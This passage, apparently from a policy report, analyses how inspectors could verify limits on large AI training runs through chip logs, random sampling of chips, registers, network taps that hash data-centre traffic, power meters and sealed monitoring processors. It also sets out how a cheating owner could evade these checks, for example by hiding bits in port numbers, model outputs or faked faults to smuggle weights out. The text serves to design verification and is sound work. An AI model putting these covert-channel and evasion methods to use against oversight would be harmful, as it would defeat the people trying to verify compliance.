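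Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, and he thinks existing techniques can in principle counter such attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out some physical attacks. States could do the most, including corrupting the supply chain. A regulator that wanted logs from companies on its own territory could therefore plausibly start with features like the H100's. Shavit's design also has to work against states, and no current chip has been shown to be secure enough for that.

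### Chips already in use

Even a perfect design would not secure the chips already sold. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might not be able to upgrade or even locate them. Owners could use these chips for training runs that the system might miss, which limits how small a run it can reliably detect. With 10,000 old chips, each a third as fast as an H100, an owner could train Chinchilla in two days or complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in five weeks.

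Shavit expects old chips to matter less as new ones become faster and more numerous. His figures imply a world stock of fewer than 2 million in 2022, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. The estimates may not count the same types of chip, but they suggest that chips from before 2023 were a minority by the end of that year. Shipments are only a rough guide to the age of the chips in use, because they don't show how many old ones owners have retired. Chips made in 2023 or later also may not be secure enough for Shavit's purpose.

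The cheapest way to upgrade an existing chip would be a firmware update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends studying whether such an update could let the processors already on AI chips do the checking. The update would be of little use if the owner could reinstall an older version without logging. The paper also recommends that companies publish the designs of their existing security components, such as the security processor on Nvidia's chips, and that researchers look for ways to make installed chips tamper-evident with seals and cameras. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a server since the inspector last saw it, but would not reveal earlier changes to the chips.

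Another option is to add a secure processor next to the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares modifications that range from new software to custom hardware, and predicts faster progress if chipmakers help. With that help, however, rivals in a treaty would again have to trust the chipmaker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The added processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, much as Shavit's firmware would, inside an enclosure that guards against tampering.

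If none of this works, owners would have to replace the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and that covers only about as many chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023. Waiting for owners to replace their chips on their usual schedule would be cheaper but slow. Ansari cites development and roll-out times that imply new on-chip mechanisms would become widespread enough between late 2031 and early 2034, if work had begun when he published in April 2026. He warns that a few companies may no longer dominate the making of advanced chips by then, which would make it harder for governments to insist on the new features.

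## How many chips would have to be inspected, and how often?

Inspectors need to examine only some of the chips. A large training run leaves snapshots on most of the chips it uses, and if inspectors find a snapshot on any one of them, the owner must produce the transcript. Shavit therefore has inspectors pick chips at random, and calculates how many they must pick to have a good chance of finding at least one that was used in a forbidden run.

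### The formula

Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number one chip can do in a day, and T the length of the run in days. The run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips. If the owner has C chips in all, the share of them in the run is:

H ÷ (a × T × C)

A chip from the run is evidence only if it took a snapshot during the run. With f snapshots a day on average, at random moments, the chance that a chip takes at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is:

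1 − e^(−f × T_m)

Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a single random pick finds evidence. The chance that n picks all miss is (1 − q)^n. To find evidence with probability p, the verifier needs:

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

A training run that lasts longer than one monitoring period spans several rounds of inspection, so the verifier can spread the chips it needs to inspect across those rounds. In each round it inspects s = n × T_m ÷ T chips, where n is the total number to inspect over the run, T_m is the length of the monitoring period, and T is the length of the run.

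An owner with 1,000 H100s could train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in about a year using only ten of them. Training it took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,630 days of work for one H100 at full speed. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in 30 days. Since the ten chips are 1 per cent of the owner's total, inspecting a chip picked at random has a 0.95 per cent chance of finding evidence of the training. For a 90 per cent chance overall, the verifier needs to inspect about 240 chips over the year, or 20 a month.

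Shavit gives the same calculation for other models and larger stocks of chips. The last three rows are projections of what bigger models might need:

| Model | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Samples a year from 1,000 chips | From 100,000 | From 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
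| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

Shavit's caption gives the length of the run, T, as 30 days, but the figures fit a 365-day run with a 30-day monitoring period. With a 30-day run, the first entry would be about 229 instead of 243.

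A shortcut gives nearly the same answers when the run uses a small share of the chips. The number of samples needed is about 2.4 times the number of runs of size H that the whole stock could complete in a year. A thousand H100s could train GPT-3 about 100 times a year, which gives roughly 240 samples. The multiplier depends on the settings, and it doubles if the required chance of detection rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

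### Runs of twice the threshold

Suppose a rule applies to training runs above H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped training just afterwards. Only later snapshots can, and a run that barely exceeds H leaves hardly any. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, where the second half is at least H operations long and leaves enough snapshots to prove a violation.

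So the 243 samples in the GPT-3 row would catch a run of twice GPT-3's size. A verifier who wanted the guarantee to start at GPT-3's size would have to halve H in the formula and take about 486 samples. Shavit thinks the gap may not matter much, since scaling research suggests that models improve slowly with extra computation. That is reasonable if the threshold is only a rough guess at where danger begins.

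### Can the owner spread the run out?

Using fewer chips for longer barely lowers an owner's chance of being caught. Each inspection is less likely to pick one of those chips, but the run goes through more inspections. With 20 inspections a month among 1,000 H100s, an owner who trained GPT-3 on 121 chips in one month would face a 91 per cent chance of detection. Using ten chips for a year would lower it to 90 per cent. Shavit found that, for runs up to 100 times longer, the probability of detection never fell by 5 per cent or more.

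The opposite approach, using many chips so briefly that most of them take no snapshot, makes the owner easier to catch. The total number of snapshots depends on the total chip time, which stays the same, so spreading the work over more chips leaves evidence on more of them. If the owner used all 1,000 chips for under four days, about 30 per cent of them would hold a snapshot, and a single round of 20 inspections would almost certainly find one.

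Several owners could also share a run. If ten companies each had 100,000 H100s and the threshold were 5 × 10²⁶ operations, checking one company for a run of that size would take about 14 samples a year. If the ten split the run equally, auditing only one of them would give the verifier a 19 per cent chance of finding evidence, and auditing all ten at the same rate would raise the chance to 88 per cent. Shavit suggests monitoring every owner in the background and treating the world's chips as one stock. An international verifier would have little choice but to do this, because a government could force its companies to pool their chips.

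### An inspectorate for the whole world

Shavit estimates how many inspections it would take to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. He assumes there are 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and aims for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would need to take about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

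A higher threshold greatly reduces the number of samples needed. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 870 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and a stock equivalent to 10 million H100s, the formula gives about 1,530 samples a year at full utilisation. Two inspectors could handle that many at Shavit's rate.

The actual stock is larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of these were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI also expected the stock to grow about threefold in 2026, as it had in 2025. In H100-equivalents, the samples needed each year are:

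| Stock of chips | For a threshold of 10²⁵ | For a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 76,400 | 1,530 |
| 12 to 16 million, operating at the end of 2025 | 91,700 to 122,000 | 1,830 to 2,450 |
| 20 million, sold by the end of 2025 | 153,000 | 3,060 |
| 60 million, if the stock tripled in 2026 | 459,000 | 9,170 |

The figure for chips sold is safer to use, because a chip in a warehouse today could be in a secret data centre next month.

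Enforcing a fixed threshold takes more inspectors as the stock of chips grows. If governments kept the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the stock tripled each year, they would need 153 inspectors at the end of 2025, 459 a year later and almost 1,400 a year after that. Better algorithms would add to the work, since developers could reach the same ability with a smaller run. Governments could limit the number of inspectors by raising the threshold as the largest runs grow, but they would then stop checking runs of a size that was at the frontier a few years earlier. Shavit expects the greatest concern to be about models near the frontier, which would remain the easiest to catch.

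All these figures assume that chips run at full speed. If a training run reached 40 per cent of full speed, it would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 1,220 samples would be enough instead of 3,060. But the definition of an H100-equivalent makes the sample counts too low. Shavit's speed for the H100 is for 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI compares chips in *AI Chip Sales* by their speed with 8-bit numbers, which it believes major AI companies now widely use for training. Chips usually run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a run would need half the chips and inspectors would need twice the samples, which roughly cancels the correction for running below full speed.

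Inspectors would also have to pick fast chips more often than slow ones. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so an owner could complete the same run in the same time with fewer than half as many chips. If every chip had an equal chance of inspection, cheats would use the fastest ones to lower the chance that any of theirs were picked.

Snapshots slow down large training jobs, and at the higher threshold the verifier could ask for fewer of them. Taking one every 100 days instead of every ten would cut the delay to a tenth. Only 26 per cent of chips would then have a snapshot after 30 days, so the number of samples needed would rise from 3,060 to about 11,200. Developers would probably prefer fewer snapshots and more samples.

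### A thousand chips per inspector

An inspector checking 1,000 chips a year would average four or five every working day. Shavit thinks this is possible, especially if owners send the servers to a central site, but he does not report a trial.

Baker's figures on the IAEA's work allow a rough comparison. In each of 2019 and 2020, the agency carried out about 2,900 inspections and verified about 25,000 seals. Baker estimates that inspectors also examined about 140,000 other items a year, assuming that 80 per cent of 700 facilities each had an inventory of 250 items. Divided among 280 inspectors, the seals and other items come to about 590 each a year. Checking a thousand chips a year would be more work, but not unreasonably more, provided that a chip takes about as long to check as a seal or a container of uranium.

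Travel is a bigger problem when the samples are few and scattered. The IAEA's figures imply about ten inspections per inspector per year. If each of the 3,060 chips needed its own visit, the job would take about 295 inspectors at that rate, instead of three or four. This is close to a worst case, because inspecting a large nuclear inventory can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks, far longer than anyone should need to check one chip, and many of the selected chips would be in the same large data centres. Even so, logistics could affect the cost much more than the number of samples does.

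Inspectors could travel less by choosing a few data centres and checking many chips at each. The formula would then not apply, because it assumes they pick each chip independently. An owner who concentrated a run in one building would escape detection whenever the inspectors chose other buildings. Shipping servers to a neutral site avoids this problem, but takes them out of service for longer.

Baker describes four kinds of inspection, some of which a single visit could combine:

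- In a diversion inspection, the operator has to produce chips that the inspector selects by serial number.
- In a search for undeclared items, inspectors count the chips in server rooms, look for chips elsewhere in the building, and watch the exits so that nobody moves hardware out ahead of them.
- In a tampering inspection, they check whether selected chips still have their required features.
- In an elimination inspection, they confirm that the owner really destroyed the chips it reported as destroyed.

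Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips a year covers only the checks on selected chips. Inspectors need time to search buildings too, however few chips they have selected. Baker also recommends short notice and random timing. An owner who learns of a visit in advance could move undeclared hardware, though they couldn't remove a hash from a secure chip.

When Baker calls the cost of inspecting chips roughly similar to the IAEA's, he means less than ten times as large:

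| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | About 2,900 | Roughly similar, with 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Output lost to interruptions, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The range for chips assumes that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion. The estimate of lost output assumes that AI chips produce all of the world's economic output, which greatly overstates the loss. It also assumes that checking one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day.

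That last number could be too low. Chips in a training job work in step, so removing one from a job on 100,000 chips might stop the rest until the operator connects a spare. If inspectors sampled 3,060 of 20 million chips a year, they would select about 15 a year from a cluster of that size. Even if each removal stopped the whole job for an hour, the cluster would lose less than 0.2 per cent of its time.

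### Does the verifier know about every chip?

The formula assumes that C, the number of chips, is known. Sampling more chips from the list cannot find a run on chips that are missing from it.

At full speed, about 15,900 H100s, or 0.08 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the threshold were 10²⁵, only 317 would be needed. A register that was 99.9 per cent complete could therefore still omit enough chips for a forbidden run. Making a register that complete is likely to be much harder than inspecting a few thousand chips.

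Sampling helps detect the removal of registered chips. If an owner moved 15,900 registered H100s to a secret site, it could not produce them when inspectors asked, and the 3,060 samples would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Chips that were never registered are the greater danger.

Shavit would start the register at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, which efficient AI chips need. An international consortium would count the silicon wafers leaving each plant and follow them to the companies that cut them up and package the chips. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Each finished chip's identity number would go into a directory under its owner's name, and the owner would report every sale or loss. Baker adds checks on what the factories buy, since unexplained purchases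 of materials could reveal undeclared production.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly. But chipmakers sold the equivalent of roughly 13 million H100s in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so hiding slightly more than 0.1 per cent of one year's output would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Public knowledge of the chips already sold is far less precise than this. The uncertainty range for most of Epoch AI's sales estimates spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, so it would be fairly easy to register most chips quickly. The remaining computing power amounts to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the chips outside the major companies it tracks.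 Governments could demand sales records and serial numbers that outside researchers do not have, but they would still have to trace chips that owners had resold or scrapped.

The register also needs to cover the countries with the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from customs records and estimates of domestic production, that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An agreement between the two could therefore cover more than four-fifths of it. If the same shares held for the 20 million H100-equivalents, the other countries would have 3.6 million, enough to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under two days. China also makes some of its own chips, so the consortium would need access to Chinese factories as well as those that supply Nvidia.

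### Distributed and exempt chips

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one forbidden run, and that a state trying to hide a run would have good reason to split it up. Four such sites could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year if they used H100s at full speed. Finishing in 30 days at the same speed would take about 39 sites. Real distributed training would be slower because the sites have to exchange data over long distances.

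This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Shavit's formula does not depend on where the chips are, so splitting a run among registered sites does not help the owner hide it. However, if small sites were exempt from the register, an owner could avoid inspection by splitting the run among them.

Exempting chips that do other work has the same problem. If owners worldwide could leave 1 per cent of 20 million H100s unmonitored, those 200,000 chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but their connection to anything outside the group would be fast enough only to answer users' requests, not to share gradients. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take more than 120 years to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

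Gaming chips could also provide unmonitored computing. Shavit leaves them out of the system, partly to avoid policing people's own computers. In 2023, an H100 could exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for a leading gaming chip. Training a large model on gaming chips was therefore possible in principle, but slow and expensive. If it became practical, Shavit thinks governments might have to look for data centres directly or regulate the high-capacity switches that connect large numbers of chips.

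### Thirty days is a long time

Under Shavit's guarantee, inspectors will find evidence within 30 days of the end of a run. In 2026, a large company could start and finish a run within that time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At full speed, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 3.3 days. OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training that year. If it put that half into one run and reached 40 per cent of full speed, the same number of operations would take about 17 days.

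The IAEA allows a month to detect the diversion of the most dangerous material, but a state still has to make that material into a weapon. A model is ready for use as soon as training ends, and its owner could copy it many times before an inspector arrived.

More frequent inspections need not require many more samples. The hashes stay on the chips, so the verifier could replace one large monthly round with smaller weekly ones. Suppose OpenAI used all its chips for a run of twice the threshold, and 20 million H100-equivalents were on the register. The second half of the run would leave snapshots on about 28 per cent of OpenAI's chips. With 59 samples a week, which keeps the total at 3,060 a year, inspectors would have a 77 per cent chance of finding one of these snapshots in the first round after the run and a 95 per cent chance by the second. However, they would have to travel more often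 and analyse the logs quickly.

To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests setting the threshold to a fraction of H and inspecting on a rolling basis. At a quarter of H, this would take about 12,200 samples a year. But the run in this example would last less than a week, so even weekly inspections might come too late to stop it. The verifier would then depend on the chips sending their logs remotely during training.

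## Could the record be kept outside the chip?

The IAEA's instruments at an enrichment plant sit outside the centrifuges, on pipes and near doorways, and the agency chooses and checks them itself. Inspectors of AI training could likewise leave the chips alone and record the data that travels between chips, the electricity the chips use and the people who open the racks. The record would then depend much less on the security of chips that the owner buys and runs.

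### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how such instruments would fit into a larger system. It assumes the prover is a state determined to hide a violation, and that the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the developer may all be helping it. The verifier can't rely on any of them, but it can send inspectors to the site.

The verifier has to confirm four things:

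- the owner did the work it declared, in the way it declared
- that work followed the rules
- no undeclared work took place in known data centres
- there are no undeclared data centres

A cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one of these, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. The report calls a set of similar methods that covers all four a layer, and describes six:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
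|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs made by the owner's own chips | The owner or chipmaker may have compromised the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The best positions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, plus partial reruns | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
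| Interviews | Employees who reveal a violation by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a violation would escape all three about 6 per cent of the time. Full independence is unlikely, though. Taps and sensors would both probably need a trusted cluster to analyse their records, so a state that compromised the cluster could defeat both layers. But a state would need engineers to defeat the technical layers, and any of them might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff.

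The report includes chip logs as one layer because they show most directly what a chip has computed. It also uses other layers because a chip built for speed is hard to secure. Separate instruments avoid this conflict between speed and security, and engineers can fit some versions to chips already sold.

Separate security devices have a poor track record too. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module with a high security certification. The argument for external instruments is only that they are easier to secure than AI chips, which are not very secure themselves.

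The personnel layers are closest to ready, since governments already run whistleblower programmes and interview staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could circumvent all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. It is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

### Taps inside the data centre

A network tap copies data as it passes along a connection. The six-layer report describes taps that would save random samples of everything entering and leaving the chips, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. The verifier would later compare the samples with the work the owner had declared.

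The most informative place for a tap is next to the chip, on its connections to memory and to neighbouring chips. Those connections carry terabytes a second, and their designs are often proprietary. Memory also shares a package with the chip, so a company would have to redesign some of its most advanced hardware to make room for a tap. Connections between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes a second, but a tap there misses whatever the chips inside one server send each other.

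No one could store all this data. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers, each with one tap recording 100 gigabytes a second. The taps would collect 1.25 petabytes a second. They would take less than 20 seconds to fill the 24 petabytes needed for a month of snapshots from 100,000 H100s. Even if the taps kept only a random millionth of the data, a month's record would take up about 3 petabytes.

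The verifier then has to work out from the samples whether the chips ran the declared program and nothing else. It could predict the traffic from the declared program, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. It could also rerun some of the kernels to check that the chip's instructions do what its designer claims. The report calls the overall analysis an unsolved problem, so better taps alone would not be enough.

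A tap with permission to send data could also test a chip's memory by filling most of it with random numbers and requesting them back. A chip that returned them all would have little room left for a hidden model at that moment. The test would interrupt normal work and would not show what the memory held between tests.

Encryption is another difficulty. If servers encrypt the data they exchange, the owner must either share the keys with a computer that both sides trust or turn the encryption off. Turning it off would make the owner's models easier to steal.

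### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Much less data crosses the boundary of a data centre than moves around inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all the data that crosses. The recording device would sit on every connection to the outside world, just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. It would hash the traffic's contents and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner would keep the contents.

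Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter that only divides light sits on the processor's outgoing optical fibre and gives the owner a copy of everything the processor sends. The owner can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the processor sends nothing else.

The verifier worries that the owner will hide messages in ordinary traffic. For example, each connection has a port number that the sender can choose fairly freely. Someone who picks 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one can send about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device would therefore replace such numbers with random ones. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and combining the two gives a result that neither side controls. The device would also release data on a fixed schedule, because the timing could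 carry a message too.

A hash doesn't hide the contents of a very short message. Language models typically choose from about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every one in advance and look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating each hash over a longer stretch of traffic.

### Recomputing a sample

The hashes become useful when the verifier asks the owner to account for some of them:

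1. The verifier picks a hash at random from its records.
2. The owner looks up which prompts and answers it covers, and sends them to a separate facility that both sides have secured.
3. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts and reconstructs the original stream of data.
4. It hashes the result and compares it with the hash from the tap.

A match shows that the declared model could have produced that traffic. If 0.1 per cent of the owner's records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance depends on the share of false records, not on how much traffic the data centre handles. If only 0.01 per cent were false, the same number of checks would have a 27 per cent chance.

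Designers must also decide how much traffic each hash covers. A hash for every small packet makes each check quick but produces an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean rerunning a month of computation.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient case, each token travels separately in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes a second. Over a year, the owner would store 1,260 petabytes and the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes. At early 2026 prices, the owner's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes.

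The facility also needs suitable hardware. Using the same type of chip as the owner is simplest, but a chipmaker working with the owner could have put a backdoor in it. The facility could instead imitate the chip in software on hardware the verifier trusts. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, checking one ten-thousandth of the owner's work would take as much computing as the owner used for all of it.

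Recomputing works best if the same calculation always gives the same answer. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes a large commercial model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. This helps with checking inference, the main purpose of their tap. Training sends far less data to the outside world, so hashes of that data would provide little evidence of how the weights were produced.

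### What never reaches the tap

An owner could train a forbidden model inside the data centre without sending anything out, so a tap at the boundary would record nothing unusual until the owner tried to remove the model. Sending a one-terabyte model out openly would take 25 seconds at 40 gigabytes a second, but the owner would have to explain the traffic.

The owner could instead send it secretly, hidden in the model's output. If a verifier reruns the model and allows for small rounding differences, the owner can hide roughly a tenth of a bit in each token. At full capacity, 200,000 chips could produce 400 million tokens a second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the owner controls all the output. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

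Some results are also much smaller than a model. An owner would need to get only one bit out of a hidden system to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. For example, the owner could send information by interrupting an answer at a chosen word and blaming a hardware fault. The researchers estimate that faking faults at a normal rate would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

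Radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry data out of the building, bypassing the tap. The design assumes that data can leave only through the monitored fibres, but it does not attempt to ensure this, so the verifier would have to. It also does not limit secret messages going in, since people can type almost anything into a prompt.

For all these reasons, a boundary tap needs help from equipment that measures how hard the chips are working.

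### Power meters and other sensors

An analog sensor measures something physical, such as electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation. The simplest arrangement is an electricity meter on the supply to each server. The meter shows when the chips were running, and the verifier checks whether the declared work accounts for all that time. The verifier also needs to check the declared work separately, for example by rerunning parts of a training transcript.

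One method counts the hours the chips were active and compares them with the hours the work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations per hour at full speed × share of full speed)

The share of full speed at which chips run is hard to know, and can range from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the program and the hardware. Suppose an honest owner runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The chips are active for 7.2 million hours and do about 10²⁵ operations. To be safe, the verifier assumes that a skilled team would have reached 50 per cent. At that speed the work would have needed only 5.8 million hours, which leaves a fifth of the chip time unexplained, enough to train Chinchilla four times.

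If the verifier assumed 40 per cent efficiency, a dishonest owner could run its declared work at 50 per cent and use the spare time for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests helping honest owners reach the efficiency that the verifier assumes. That would reduce false alarms but require sharing engineering skills with a rival.

Another method estimates the number of operations from the electricity:

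operations = average power × time × operations per unit of energy

The last term changes with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed, its temperature and how often it reads from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips' output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. The verifier would also have to allow for calculations that training programs repeat to save memory.

A more ambitious method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. To find the expected pattern, the verifier could run the same program on similar chips in a trusted cluster. The report recommends testing whether an owner could finish the declared work in less time while preserving its pattern.

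A few standard power meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling and other equipment. Ansari considers power monitoring at that scale ready to use now for finding large concentrations of computing. He notes that it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence, and that no published study gives its false alarm rate. Precise readings for individual chips might require thousands of sensors and changes to the server.

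The data would not have to leave the building. Inspectors could read the meters on site while the owner watched. The owner could examine a random selection of the meters for hidden functions, much as Iran examined a sample IAEA camera in 2021. Tamper-evident housings would protect the meters, but inspectors would also need to look for hidden cables and generators that bypassed them.

### Cameras

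Cameras in a data centre could guard the chips, as in Baker's scheme for tracking them, and could also show whether anyone had interfered with a tap or meter since the inspectors' last visit. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that reveal tampering and that the owner does not control.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could immediately start visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras, if owners let them in. Cameras are therefore the most practical of the external instruments, but they reveal the least about computing, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats them as a supplement. They mainly protect the rest of the system, because a meter's readings are of little use if someone could have rewired it unseen.

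The IAEA also checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could visit data centres under construction too, because a hidden room full of chips would be much harder to find once the walls were finished.

### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a compromise between changing the chip and watching it from outside. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the AI chip and its memory share a sealed enclosure with a second device called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state. Several AI chips could share one enclosure and one processor.

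Because the guarantee processor is close to the chip, it could record traffic that a tap between servers would miss. It could log samples or summaries, sign them and encrypt them so that only the intended recipient could read them. The recipient could be the chip's owner, a regulator or another guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could also compare the chip's memory with the work the owner declared.

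The enclosure is meant to prevent tampering as well as reveal it, which is a higher standard than the IAEA sets for its seals and cameras, and harder to meet. One version would destroy the chip if it detected an attempt to break in. That could be expensive for an honest owner if a knock during maintenance set off the mechanism.

Ansari thinks a single sealed processor would be easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip. But an attacker who defeated that processor would defeat all monitoring of the chips it served. Nobody had published an answer to how much a chip would slow down if the processor handled all its data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers adapting the network card, which already handles a server's traffic. This might be easier to build, but the card couldn't monitor data exchanged between chips inside the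 server.

The processor could also block forbidden work instead of only recording what the chip does. This would deal with hidden data centres, since the chips in them would not run forbidden programs. But it would face the same objection as a remote power to disable chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that several parties should have to approve any such action. A processor that only keeps a record would avoid much of this problem, and would be enough for an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

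### Installing the equipment

External instruments let the owner and the verifier examine the same simple device. They could agree on a public design, watch the factory make the device and take some finished units apart. The owner could limit how much data the device sends and check what that data contains.

The number of devices is a serious obstacle. The most precise systems would need a tap or sensor for every AI chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Even one device for every eight chips would mean 2.5 million devices for a stock of 20 million H100s, while the IAEA maintains only about 1,400 cameras. Metering each rack would require fewer devices still, but the accounts would contain larger errors.

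A boundary tap needs far less equipment, and companies already sell some of the parts. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses dozens of programmable taps to record exactly when messages pass through its network. The comparison is useful because financial regulators also deal with traders who try to hide their activity. However, a state that runs a data centre owns the building that houses the taps, which the traders do not.

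### Prototypes and adoption

Cankaya and colleagues had not built their device when they published the design in June 2026. Their simulation, written in Python, ran at about 39 megabits a second. The 100,000-chip data centre in their example would send data about 8,000 times as fast. The simulation's speed is a poor guide to a real device's, because other researchers have built equipment that cleans up network traffic at 100 gigabits a second. A demonstration could consist of one AI server, one tap and one server for checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

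Such a demonstration would show whether the parts work together, but not whether inspectors could secure a real data centre against its owner. The designers expect that to be the main difficulty at full scale.

Governments that set rules based on training computation have relied on developers to report it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with developers. Ansari found in April 2026 that none of the three had an independent technical way to check the reported figures. This means none had adopted chip logs or external instruments for that purpose. His review does not cover the rest of 2026 or private trials inside companies.

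In a pilot of a related technology, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run safety tests on confidential computing hardware. This hardware does not record what a data centre's other chips are doing.

Funding has been small compared with the cost of the hardware. Researchers received $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, and funders expected to provide another $2 to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with pilot projects, then inviting leading security experts to attack the equipment before manufacturing it in large numbers.
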